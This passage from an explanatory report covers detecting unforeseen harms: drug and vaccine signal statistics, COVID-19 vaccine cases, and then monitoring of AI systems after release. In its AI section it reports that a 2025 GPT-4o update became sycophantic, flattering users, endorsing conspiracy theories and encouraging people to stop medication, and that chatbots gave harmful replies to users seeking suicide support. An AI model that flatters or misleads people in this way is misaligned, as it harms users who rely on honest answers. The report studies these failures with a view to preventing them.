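The share of reports that mention hearing loss is therefore ten times as high for this drug as for the others. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.7 to 17.6. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a drug and an event as a statistical signal if the lower end of that interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports, so this pair would qualify.

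The PRR is unreliable when there are very few reports. Imagine a drug with 100 reports, one of which describes an event so rare that only 0.01 reports of it would be expected. A simple ratio of observed to expected reports is 100, although it rests on a single patient. The information component (IC) reduces this problem by adding a half to both numbers:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)).

O is the number of reports observed, and E is the number expected if the event were as common among this drug's reports as in the whole database. An IC of zero means that the two are equal, and each additional unit means a doubling. In the hearing loss example, 612 of the database's 501,000 reports mention hearing loss, so

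E = 1,000 × 612/501,000 ≈ 1.22

IC = log₂(12.5/1.72) ≈ 2.9.

That corresponds to a ratio of about 7.3, somewhat below 10. For the single report,

IC = log₂(1.5/0.51) ≈ 1.6,

which corresponds to a ratio of only 2.9 instead of 100. However rare the event is, one report can never raise this ratio above 1.5/0.5, or 3. Analysts usually also require the lower end of the IC's 95% interval to be above zero. For the 12 reports it is about 1.9, so they pass, but for the single report it is about −2.2.

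Even with such precautions, many signals are false. The four databases contain 8,485 drugs and 24,537 terms, which make more than 200 million possible pairs, some of which will have high ratios by chance. Other false signals come from the illness the drug treats. A diabetes drug, for example, will have many reports of high blood sugar. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase for the WHO, warns in *How to understand data on side effects* that further analysis often finds no link between the medicine and the reported effect.

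### Missing reports and missing denominators

Most people who suffer a side effect never report it. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Similarly, Pkhakadze (2026), in *Gap in Safety Detection*, says that voluntary systems capture only 5–10% of serious reactions outside hospitals. If people report 6% of cases, 12 reports represent about 200 patients. But nobody knows the percentage for a particular drug and harm, so multiplying reports by a standard factor is little better than guessing.

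Under-reporting can bias the PRR because people under-report some harms more than others. If they under-reported everything equally, both shares would stay the same. A doctor is more likely to report a strange rash two days after a patient's first dose than a heart attack in an elderly patient who has taken the drug for three years. If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks by a tenth, nothing about the extra cases will lead a doctor to suspect the drug. Spontaneous reports therefore reveal rare, sudden and peculiar harms well but often miss a slightly higher rate of a common one.

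The databases also lack a denominator, the number of people who used the drug. A thousand reports might come from ten thousand users or ten million. Disproportionality analysis can be done without this number, but it doesn't measure how often users are harmed. A drug that doubled the rate of every kind of harm could have a PRR of 1 for all of them. *Autoimmune Reporting Signals in FAERS Reports Listing COVID-19 Vaccines as Suspect Products* gives the missing denominator as one reason to treat such results only as hypotheses. To estimate the risk, investigators have to count the users and compare the rate of cases among them with the background rate.

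Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. If a news story about hearing loss prompts 20 more users to report it, the drug in the earlier example will have 32 such reports out of 1,020, and its PRR will rise from 10 to 26 even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. If the story instead prompts 20,000 users to report headaches, only 12 of the drug's 21,000 reports will be of hearing loss, and the signal will disappear as the PRR falls to about 0.5.

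The second kind of distortion probably affected COVID-19 vaccines, which drew enormous attention and, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres, account for 58% of all reports in VAERS. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* describes the signal for this syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after the Janssen vaccine. Systems that follow vaccinated people directly had found a higher risk. In VAERS, the IC and a ratio similar to the PRR pointed to an excess, but the PRR and a fourth measure did not reach their thresholds, probably because the huge number of reports about other effects of the vaccine diluted the signal.

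Two products that cause the same harm can also hide each other's signals. If both cause heart inflammation, reports about the second raise the share of heart inflammation reports in the comparison group for the first. Statisticians call this masking, and it has become a political issue in the United States. Ron Johnson (2026), the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, said in a statement to the subcommittee that Ana Szarfman, an FDA expert on searching these data, had warned senior colleagues on 1 March 2021 that their method would mask signals for COVID-19 vaccines. Masking is a well-known weakness of disproportionality analysis, so such a warning would have been reasonable. Johnson also describes the reports as "overwhelming evidence of harm", but the number of reports cannot show that, because many vaccinated people would have fallen ill or died in those months anyway.

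### How two harms of COVID-19 vaccines came to light

The vaccinations of 2021 led to the discovery of two serious but rare harms. One was a syndrome of blood clots with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. It followed the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines, which use a modified adenovirus. The other was myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, which followed the mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna. The American trials had not estimated the risk of either. Luo, Du and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Comparability of clinical trials and spontaneous reporting data regarding COVID-19 vaccine safety* that the trials probably had too few cases or followed people too briefly.

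Before any of these vaccines was in general use, safety experts had listed events to watch for. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network for vaccine safety, approved its first list for COVID-19 vaccines on 5 March 2020. The network based it on the first published accounts of patients in China, because a vaccine might cause some of the same problems as the disease. It then searched new papers every day for further complications. Its later *Priority List of Adverse events of special interest* has separate entries for myocarditis, thrombosis (clotting) and a low platelet count. FDA officials had also listed all three separately in a working list in October 2020.

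Myocarditis was therefore on a watch list before vaccination began, while the clotting syndrome was a new combination of two listed events. But inclusion on a watch list means only that a vaccine might have an effect, not that anyone predicts it will. The product information at approval listed neither harm, so both were unforeseen by the definition used for plans.

Britain began using the AstraZeneca vaccine on 4 January 2021. On 7 March the Austrian medicines authority suspended one batch after a vaccinated woman died of a clotting disorder and another developed a clot in her lung. Within days, doctors in Norway and Germany were comparing patients who had very few platelets and clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. A shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding, so the combination struck the doctors as odd. Teams led by Andreas Greinacher in Germany and Nina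 Schultz in Norway examined 16 patients between them and found unusual antibodies that activate platelets. On 7 April, three months after the vaccine's first use, EMA concluded that the syndrome should be listed as a very rare side effect.

The American authorities were able to act faster because they already knew from the AstraZeneca cases in Europe what to look for. People in the United States began receiving the Janssen vaccine in early March 2021, and on 13 April the authorities paused its use for ten days, after six cases among nearly seven million doses. In VAERS data up to September, Luo and colleagues found thrombosis in 2.7% of the reports on the Janssen vaccine, compared with 0.5% to 1.1% for the Pfizer and Moderna doses. Publicity may account for some of the difference, since the pause had been in the news by then and the share of reports mentioning thrombosis had risen over time.

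The link between mRNA vaccines and myocarditis took longer to establish. Mass vaccination with the Pfizer vaccine began in the United States and Israel in December 2020. Doctors in Israel and in the American military noticed cases in the first months of 2021, and it is hard to say who was first. Israel's health ministry announced a probable link in young men in early June, and the FDA added a warning to both mRNA vaccines on 25 June, more than six months after their first use.

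One reason for the delay is that myocarditis has other causes, including COVID-19, so a single case after vaccination did not look unusual. The risk was also concentrated in young men after the second dose, and most countries vaccinated older people first. Pooling all ages and doses would have made the effect look much weaker. In the VAERS reports that Luo and colleagues analysed, myocarditis appeared in 0.3% of reports after the first Pfizer dose and 0.8% after the second. For Moderna, the figures were 0.2% and 0.5%. Publicity about a particular brand cannot easily explain a difference between two doses of the same vaccine.

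Regulators thus took about twice as long to add a warning about myocarditis, which was on the watch lists, as about the clotting syndrome, a combination that was missing from them. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, and the lists may well have made it easier to confirm the link with myocarditis once someone suspected it. In both cases, though, doctors with unusual patients raised the suspicion. The clotting syndrome was easier to notice because almost nobody has it without the vaccine.

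## Scanning every recorded outcome without a hypothesis

A spontaneous report depends on somebody suspecting what caused a harm, but staff at hospitals and insurers fill in routine records whether or not they suspect anything. In an untargeted scan, analysts can search these records for any outcome that became more common after a plan began, without having to guess beforehand which outcome will change.

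Testing every recorded outcome produces false alarms. Suppose a city introduces a new hospital timetable, and an analyst tests 200 recorded outcomes, from missed dialysis sessions to staff sick leave, for a change at the 5% level. Even if the timetable has changed nothing, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 outcomes will appear to have changed. Trial investigators limit this problem by naming only a few endpoints in advance, but an analyst looking for unforeseen harms has to test all 200 outcomes.

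### Three ways to limit false alarms

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 200 outcomes, a p-value must be 0.05/200 = 0.00025 or less to count as significant. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 200 × 0.00025 = 5%, whether or not the outcomes are related.

The correction also makes real harms harder to detect. Suppose the timetable does cause more falls on the wards, and a single test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The measured increase would then average 2.8 standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of chance variation. A single test requires a result of at least 1.96 standard errors, but the corrected test requires 3.66. This lowers the chance of detecting the increase to about 20%, and the city would need about 2.6 times as much data to restore the 80% chance.

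Analysts who can tolerate a few false alarms can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of false alarms among the outcomes they flag. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. To hold the rate at 5%, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Rank the 200 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position *k* a limit of *k* × 0.05/200.
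3. Find the last position where the p-value is no higher than its limit.
4. Flag the outcome in that position and all those ranked before it.

Suppose the ranking begins like this, and every later p-value is above its limit:

| Position | Outcome | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed dialysis sessions | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | Late cancer diagnoses | 0.0006 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | Uncollected prescriptions | 0.0007 | 0.00075 |
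| 4 | Ambulance calls | 0.0009 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | Staff sick leave | 0.0030 | 0.00125 |

The analyst flags the first four outcomes, including late cancer diagnoses, even though these missed their own limit. With Bonferroni, the analyst would have flagged only the missed dialysis sessions. Flagging four is justified because 200 tests with a threshold of 0.001 produce about 0.2 false alarms by chance, which is 5% of four. At that threshold, the analyst would have about a 31% chance of detecting the extra falls. The advantage over Bonferroni depends on how many outcomes really changed, and nearly disappears if only one did.

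The analyst can also divide the patients at random into two halves, search one half at the 5% level, and use the other to test only what she found. If the search yields ten candidates, she needs a p-value of 0.05/10 = 0.005 or less to confirm one. Each half contains less information than the full data, so the increase in falls now averages only 2.0 standard errors. It has about a 51% chance of being found in the search and a 20% chance of then being confirmed, so the chance of passing both tests is about 10%.

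That is half the power of Bonferroni on the full data, but she can regroup outcomes, invent new ones or look at odd subgroups without counting her attempts, because only the tests on the confirmation sample need correcting. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the harm's size, since she picked her candidates partly because chance had exaggerated them in the first half. She could instead search all of this year's data and confirm the results in next year's patients, but more people would be exposed while she waits. Either way, confirmation guards against chance but not bias. If a flu epidemic filled the wards in the month the timetable changed, both halves of the data would show its effects.

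### The tree-based scan statistic

Medical diagnoses overlap, so it is hard to count distinct outcomes. One doctor may record a fever as "fever, unspecified" and another as "postvaccination fever", and both codes belong to a broader category of fevers. Testing only the narrow codes may split a harm into groups too small to detect, while testing only broad categories may hide it among unrelated cases. In 2003, the statistician Martin Kulldorff and his colleagues proposed the tree-based scan statistic, or TreeScan, which tests every level at once. They first used it on deaths from occupational disease and applied it to drugs in 2013.

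The analyst arranges the diagnoses in a tree, with body systems as the largest branches and single codes as the leaves. Each branching point or leaf is a node. Suppose a node contains *n* cases, *a* of them among people exposed to a drug and *b* among the unexposed, and a fraction *q* of all the people were exposed. If the drug makes no difference, about *nq* of the cases should be among the exposed. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than no difference:

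LLR = *a* ln(*a*/*nq*) + *b* ln(*b*/*n*(1 − *q*)).

The log-likelihood ratio is set to zero if the exposed group has no excess of cases. With two groups of equal size, 30 cases among the exposed and 10 among the unexposed give 30 ln(30/20) + 10 ln(10/20) ≈ 5.2.

A value of 5.2 would be strong evidence about a diagnosis chosen in advance, but in a tree with thousands of nodes some values will be high by chance. Park, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, describe how the method adjusts for this. The software generates 9,999 random datasets in which the drug has no effect, records the highest value in each one's tree, and ranks the real value among these maxima. If the real value ranks 40th out of 10,000, the p-value is 0.004, meaning that a tree with no real effects would contain a value this high only 0.4% of the time.

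The simulated trees have the same overlaps as the real one, so the method does not overcorrect for them. In one vaccine study, 1,195 of the 1,354 cases in a fever category had the code "fever, unspecified". A Bonferroni correction would count the category and the code as two separate tests, although they contain mostly the same cases.

### Searching for a time window

People who decline a vaccine differ in many ways from those who accept it, so analysts often have no good unvaccinated comparison group. They can instead compare different days in the same person's life. If a vaccine has no effect, new diagnoses should be spread evenly over the weeks that follow it. If it causes harm soon after vaccination, diagnoses will cluster in that period. Lasting differences between people, such as sex or a chronic illness, cannot create a cluster because each person is compared only with themselves.

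The analyst does not need to know when the harm should appear. Yih, Daley and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses*, followed people for 56 days after a booster and tested every window of 2 to 28 days that began on day 1 or later. For example, they compared days 7 to 10 with days 1 to 6 and 11 to 56. The formula stays the same, except that *q* is now the window's share of the 56 days.

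In this study, 20 people had a new diagnosis of acute myocarditis after a Pfizer booster, eight of them on day 3 or 4. An even spread would put 20 × 2/56 ≈ 0.71 cases in those two days, so

LLR = 8 ln(8/0.71) + 12 ln(12/19.29) ≈ 13.6,

close to the study's own figure of 13.0. The p-value after correction was 0.0163. Yih and her colleagues had set a cut-off of 0.01, so the myocarditis cases did not count as a cluster.

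If the test had been limited beforehand to myocarditis on those two days, the chance of seeing eight or more of the 20 cases there would have been about 1 in 4 million. In the scan, the chance of a result this strong was about 1 in 61. The search therefore weakened the evidence as much as a Bonferroni correction for roughly 70,000 tests would have. A realistic targeted test would have used a longer window and produced weaker results, because nobody could have known the exact days in advance, but the loss of power is still very large.

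### COVID-19 vaccines in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The booster study used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and nine healthcare organisations monitor more than 12 million people. From December 2020, its staff checked weekly whether any of 23 prespecified outcomes had become more common after COVID-19 vaccination. They also ran untargeted scans of hospital and emergency department diagnoses. Yih's team reported the scan of first vaccinations in *A broad assessment of COVID-19 vaccine safety using tree-based data-mining* (2023). *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) covers the later boosters, which targeted two variants of the virus.

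| Scan | Vaccinated | Follow-up | Main clusters besides common or unspecified reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vaccinations, 2020–2021 | 4.1 million Pfizer, 2.6 million Moderna, 0.4 million Janssen | 70 days (Janssen 56) | Myocarditis or pericarditis (Pfizer); chest pain and palpitations, COVID-19 and its complications (Pfizer and Moderna); walking problems and muscle weakness (Janssen) |
| First boosters after an mRNA vaccine, to April 2022 | 2.5 million Pfizer, 1.9 million Moderna | 56 days | Hives, allergy and rash (Moderna); COVID-19 (both) |
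| Bivalent boosters, to November 2022 | 1.0 million Pfizer, 0.4 million Moderna | 56 days | Influenza, cough and COVID-19 (Pfizer) |

Several of these clusters were not harms of the vaccines. COVID-19 was more common in the first days or weeks after vaccination because the vaccines had not yet taken effect. Their later protection reduced cases, which made the early ones look like an excess. The researchers traced the Janssen cluster of walking problems and muscle weakness to practices at one site. After the bivalent boosters, influenza and cough appeared towards the end of follow-up, when winter viruses were spreading. A city that introduced its timetable everywhere on 1 October would have the same problem, since winter illnesses would increase a few weeks later whatever the timetable did.

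Myocarditis after the first two Pfizer doses was a real harm. The cases clustered 23 to 26 days after the first dose, probably in the week after the second. But doctors had noticed it and the FDA had warned of it well before the scan was published. The scan also detected no significant cluster of myocarditis among the 2.6 million people who received Moderna's vaccine, although the FDA's warning covered that vaccine too. After the boosters, weekly monitoring of prespecified outcomes detected a myocarditis signal that the scan missed. Yih and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of boosters and the statistical power lost by searching so many diagnoses and time windows.

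The most distinctive finding in the booster study was a delayed skin reaction to Moderna's vaccine. Of 519 cases of hives, 283 occurred on days 11 to 15, compared with about 46 expected if the cases had been spread evenly. The earlier scan had not detected this reaction, but doctors had already described it in medical journals after first, second and booster doses. It is usually mild. The booster study added an estimate of about 14 extra hospital or emergency cases per 100,000 boosters.

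In these three studies, the scans did not reveal any important harm before doctors or targeted monitoring did. They confirmed some harms and missed others. The clotting syndrome after the Janssen vaccine was too rare for the scans to detect. At the rate known when the American authorities paused that vaccine, the expected number of cases among the scan's 0.4 million Janssen recipients was about a third of one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scanning, because these scans were run retrospectively on vaccines that thousands of doctors were already watching closely. A scan is probably more useful for a product or plan that attracts less attention. Scans can also run continuously as data arrive, though this is uncommon.

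The researchers also had to judge which clusters to investigate. Among people aged 65 and over who received a second Janssen dose, seven of 20 cases of viral pneumonia fell on days 29 and 30. The p-value was 0.0082, which met the cut-off that myocarditis had missed. Yih and colleagues did not investigate this cluster because the vaccine could not plausibly cause viral pneumonia. Chance is a good explanation, because they ran 17 separate analyses for different boosters and age groups, and TreeScan corrects for multiple testing only within each analysis. The probability of at least one false cluster across all 17 was therefore up to about 17%. Still, an unforeseen harm may well look implausible when it first appears, so auditors who dismiss such clusters should at least record them and check them against later data.

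### Comparisons with other methods

Park and colleagues compared TreeScan with the methods that regulators use on spontaneous reports. In simulated data without any real effects, TreeScan with a 5% cut-off produced at least one false signal in about 5% of datasets. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) did so in nearly all datasets when a signal required only that the lower end of its interval exceed 1. Park and colleagues then gave 5% of the outcomes a real increase of 1.2 to 10 times. TreeScan detected 39% of these, and almost none of its signals were false. With a stricter cut-off of 2, the PRR detected 62%, but more than a third of its signals were false. No method did best on every measure, and they recommend using several.

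Methods are harder to score on real data, because nobody has a complete list of a product's harms. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used 1,135 Korean reports on pneumococcal vaccines, which mentioned 101 kinds of adverse event. The information component (IC) produced 40 signals, the PRR 19 and TreeScan 15. A method the FDA uses, which strongly discounts small numbers of reports, produced one. The only signal that all the methods produced was cellulitis, a skin infection.

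Lee and colleagues checked the signals against the reactions listed on the vaccines' labels and found TreeScan the most accurate, at 70.3%. Their figures imply that 41 of the 101 events were listed, and that TreeScan detected 13 of these and two unlisted events. The IC detected 21 listed events and 19 unlisted ones. A method that never gave a signal would have been 59% accurate, because it would have been right about the 60 unlisted events, so TreeScan's score is less impressive than it sounds. This scoring is also a poor guide to how well a method finds unforeseen harms, because it counts a signal for a real harm missing from the label as a mistake. A method that detected every listed reaction and nothing else would get a perfect score.

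The same problem affects most of these comparisons. In *Post-marketing surveillance study on influenza vaccine in South Korea*, seven of 36 signals were for events not on the label, which could be discoveries or false alarms. Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, tested the within-person scan on two large trials of a shingles vaccine from GSK, their employer. After the first dose, the scan detected 21 of 72 known reactions, while comparisons with the placebo group detected 14 with a Bonferroni correction and 15 with control of the false discovery rate. But experts judged only 60% of the scan's alerts to be clearly correct, compared with 90% and 86% for the two placebo comparisons. People in the placebo group also reported more problems in the first days, perhaps because any injection can hurt and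 they were keeping diaries, so some early clusters may have had little to do with the vaccine.

Haguinet and colleagues also tested the corrections for multiplicity by shuffling the vaccine and placebo groups at random, so that no real difference remained. With the false discovery rate set at 15%, at most 15% of the shuffles should in theory have produced any false alarms, but almost all of them did. The most likely reason is that the underlying test used an approximation that works badly for rare events, producing inaccurate p-values that no correction can fix.

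Signals that are not due to chance may still have causes other than the drug. Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, scanned the records of 3.4 million Americans for harms of two antifungal and two diabetes drugs. Using TreeScan, they found 71 signals, many of them overlapping. Some were for known harms, such as heart failure with the diabetes drug pioglitazone, which had 44 cases when about seven were expected. Most of the others probably resulted from confounding by indication, in which people who receive a treatment already differ in risk from those who do not. For example, pioglitazone had a strong signal for eye disorders, but diabetes itself damages the eyes.

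The broadest survey so far is *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It covers 44 TreeScan studies up to May 2025, including 16 on vaccine safety and 10 on drug safety. Thirty-three of the 44 reported statistically significant adverse events. Li and colleagues write that some of the signals were new, but they did not count how many later proved to be real harms or assess the quality of the studies. They also warn that studies with negative results may have gone unpublished. The review therefore does not show how often TreeScan reveals a previously unknown harm.

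The method can search any outcomes that analysts can arrange in a tree. Li and colleagues list studies that searched for unexpected benefits of existing drugs and for problems with particular batches of a vaccine. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* describes how New York City's health department used a family tree of viral and bacterial genomes to look for new COVID-19 variants and salmonella outbreaks. A city could similarly arrange hospital incidents by department, ward and type.

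### Outcomes that nobody codes

A scan covers only the outcomes that someone has recorded and coded, and analysts usually exclude some of these. Before their search, Brown and colleagues removed diagnoses they thought unlikely to be sudden drug reactions, including cancers, pregnancy conditions and birth defects. This was reasonable for their four drugs, but the same search could not have detected the limb defects from thalidomide or the cancers from diethylstilboestrol. To preserve statistical power, analysts have to decide which outcomes are plausible, which brings back some of the guesswork that a scan is meant to avoid.

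The booster study covered less than its thousands of diagnoses suggest. Yih and colleagues counted only diagnoses from hospitals and emergency departments, so they would have missed reactions that people endured at home or took to their family doctor. They also excluded anyone who had received a related diagnosis in the previous 400 days. This kept old illnesses from looking like new ones, but it also meant that worsening of existing asthma would have produced no signal. The study would also have missed harms that began after day 56 or were spread evenly over the 56 days, since neither would have formed a cluster.

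The tree reflects what doctors already know. Its branches mostly follow parts of the body, but one cause can produce illnesses in several branches. Blood clots and a shortage of platelets, for example, belong to different branches, so a scan would have counted the two parts of the clotting syndrome separately. Analysts can add such combinations to a tree, but only after someone has thought of them.

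For the hospital timetable, the outcomes that nobody recorded may matter more than the choice of statistical method, because no correction or simulation can recover them. The city's 200 measures might include missed appointments and emergency admissions because managers already use those figures. They probably would not include the wages a daughter loses when she has to take her father to a clinic across town.

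## Unpredicted behaviour of AI systems after release

AI companies also miss behaviours they did not think to test for, which users may then discover after a model's release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of a behaviour the company had no test for.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model more sycophantic, so its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of quality. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount complaints that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories.

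OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned deliberate misuse, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version.

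The question sets generally gave good results, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to weigh this vague unease against the good test results, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

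OpenAI's training method helps explain the update's good results. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a more flattering model could do better on it, and a larger test might only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

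OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the changes separately could not show this combined effect.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. To limit the damage, late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had an easier task than the regulators who needed months to add warnings about the COVID-19 vaccines, because the behaviour was common and appeared at once, and the company could replace the product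 for everyone without users having to do anything.

OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B test results were good. It would also give testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy test is a new prespecified endpoint, so it should catch sycophancy if it returns, but the testers and volunteers are more likely to notice a different problem.

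### Unforeseen or unmeasured

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, but its work on the problem had not yet led to a test that an update had to pass. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model.

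Even so, as far as OpenAI's account shows, the harm was unforeseen under the definition used for plans. A rule against a behaviour, like an entry on a vaccine watch list, is not a prediction that the behaviour will happen. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, did not announce it in advance, and later admitted that its release notes had included too little about the changes.

The harm was therefore both unforeseen and unmeasured, and the lack of measurement was much easier to correct. A company can list every behaviour that its own rules for a model forbid and check that a test exists for each. This would have exposed the missing test before April 2025, though it would not help with a harm that nobody at the company could name.

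### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues argue that the complaints about GPT-4o worked because examples of sycophancy spread easily on social media. Sycophancy affected nearly everyone who used the model, and people could show it in a single screenshot, often a funny one. Likes and reposts on Twitter served as a crude count of how many people had seen the same behaviour. A fault that affects a small group, or that takes weeks to develop, is much harder to turn into a popular post.

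Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which heavy ChatGPT users had developed "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had begun weeks before the April update, so the update could not fully explain them. National magazines covered the stories, but Dai and colleagues found no response from OpenAI as decisive as the rollback. They accept that the problem was harder to fix, but they also suspect that individual stories put less pressure on the company because the stories did not show a pattern in the model's behaviour.

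They propose a formal system instead, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has three components:

1. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. Some patterns in the reports lead the administrator to act, for example by restoring an earlier version.

VAERS already does roughly this kind of open-ended surveillance for vaccines. For an AI system, the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could collect the reports. A developer knows when it changed the AI and can fix it, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body knows little beyond what is in the reports and has to rely on publicity or the courts to get problems fixed. A hospital is somewhere in between. If its doctors use an AI tool to write appointment notes, it can collect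 their corrections, notice, for example, that the tool often makes mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, and press the supplier to fix the problem.

The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD mainly collect news stories about any AI system. One entry concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. Such incidents are worth recording, but the stories are of little use for estimating how often a particular program fails. Flaw disclosure schemes, such as rewards for people who find faults, do concern particular systems, but they usually treat each report as a separate fault to repair and don't look for patterns across reports.

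Other fields show the value of combining reports most clearly. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. FairFare, a project that collects ride-hailing drivers' pay records, did produce statistics that influenced legislation. But it set out to measure pay, so it is better evidence that statistics can influence legislation than that they can reveal unexpected harms.

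Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so its performance can only be inferred from similar systems in other fields. Under-reporting and missing denominators would presumably be as troublesome as they are for drugs. Patients may not know that an AI system planned the hospital's timetable, so the administrator would do better to invite reports about hospital care in general and look for links to the timetable afterwards.

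### Borrowing from drug safety

Some researchers call the monitoring of AI systems in use algorithmovigilance, after pharmacovigilance. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) discusses which methods from drug safety could suit AI in healthcare and elsewhere.

The analogy is imperfect because an AI system's performance can change more easily than a drug's. An algorithm that was accurate at approval can become inaccurate even if nobody alters it. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* lists several causes, including new kinds of patients, new equipment, policy changes and the seasons. Developers also alter their models often. By the time of the sycophancy problem, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A report about ChatGPT should therefore give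 the version, or at least the date, because the product's name alone does not identify the model.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, studied reporting systems in health, transport and digital security to design one for AI. They recommend initially requiring developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger safety. Users and others could report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue that broad requirements would discourage firms from taking part and give regulators more poor reports than they could handle.

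This advice could undermine the search for unforeseen harms, because a regulator can list only the types of event it has thought of. A limit based on severity, such as "any death or serious injury that the system may have contributed to", would avoid this problem. It is narrow but covers causes that nobody has imagined. American drug rules already work this way for serious unexpected reactions. The voluntary channel would remain open for all other events.

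*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It adds that existing regulators may already have the power to deal with many of the harms such reporting uncovers.

### More harm or more use

If reports about an AI system double in a year, the system may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or people may have become more likely to report its faults. Self-driving cars are a rare case in which investigators can separate these explanations. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it has records of the miles driven, so anyone can calculate collisions per mile. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and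 colleagues (2026) used these figures as a benchmark for 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They concluded that statistical models of such incidents could not determine the risk without experts to interpret them.

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven for vehicles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate one. The paper examines how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm when Americans seek support about it.

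| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds, while the share of conversations that contained one fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because use is growing faster than harm. They would call it "escalating" if the harm per conversation had grown too. They ran simulations to allow for uncertainty in their figures, and put the probability of "mitigating" at 59% and of "escalating" at 10%. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trends were too unclear to classify.

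The estimates depend on some strong assumptions. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all American chatbot users. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% from October. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals are probably too high. The trend is more reliable if the error was similar in both years.

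A count of news stories would have given a different impression. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, which could suggest that chatbots had become six times as dangerous. But the more careful method requires analysts to name a harm before they can estimate it, and Mengesha and colleagues say that their approach will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm.

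### Legal duties to monitor and report

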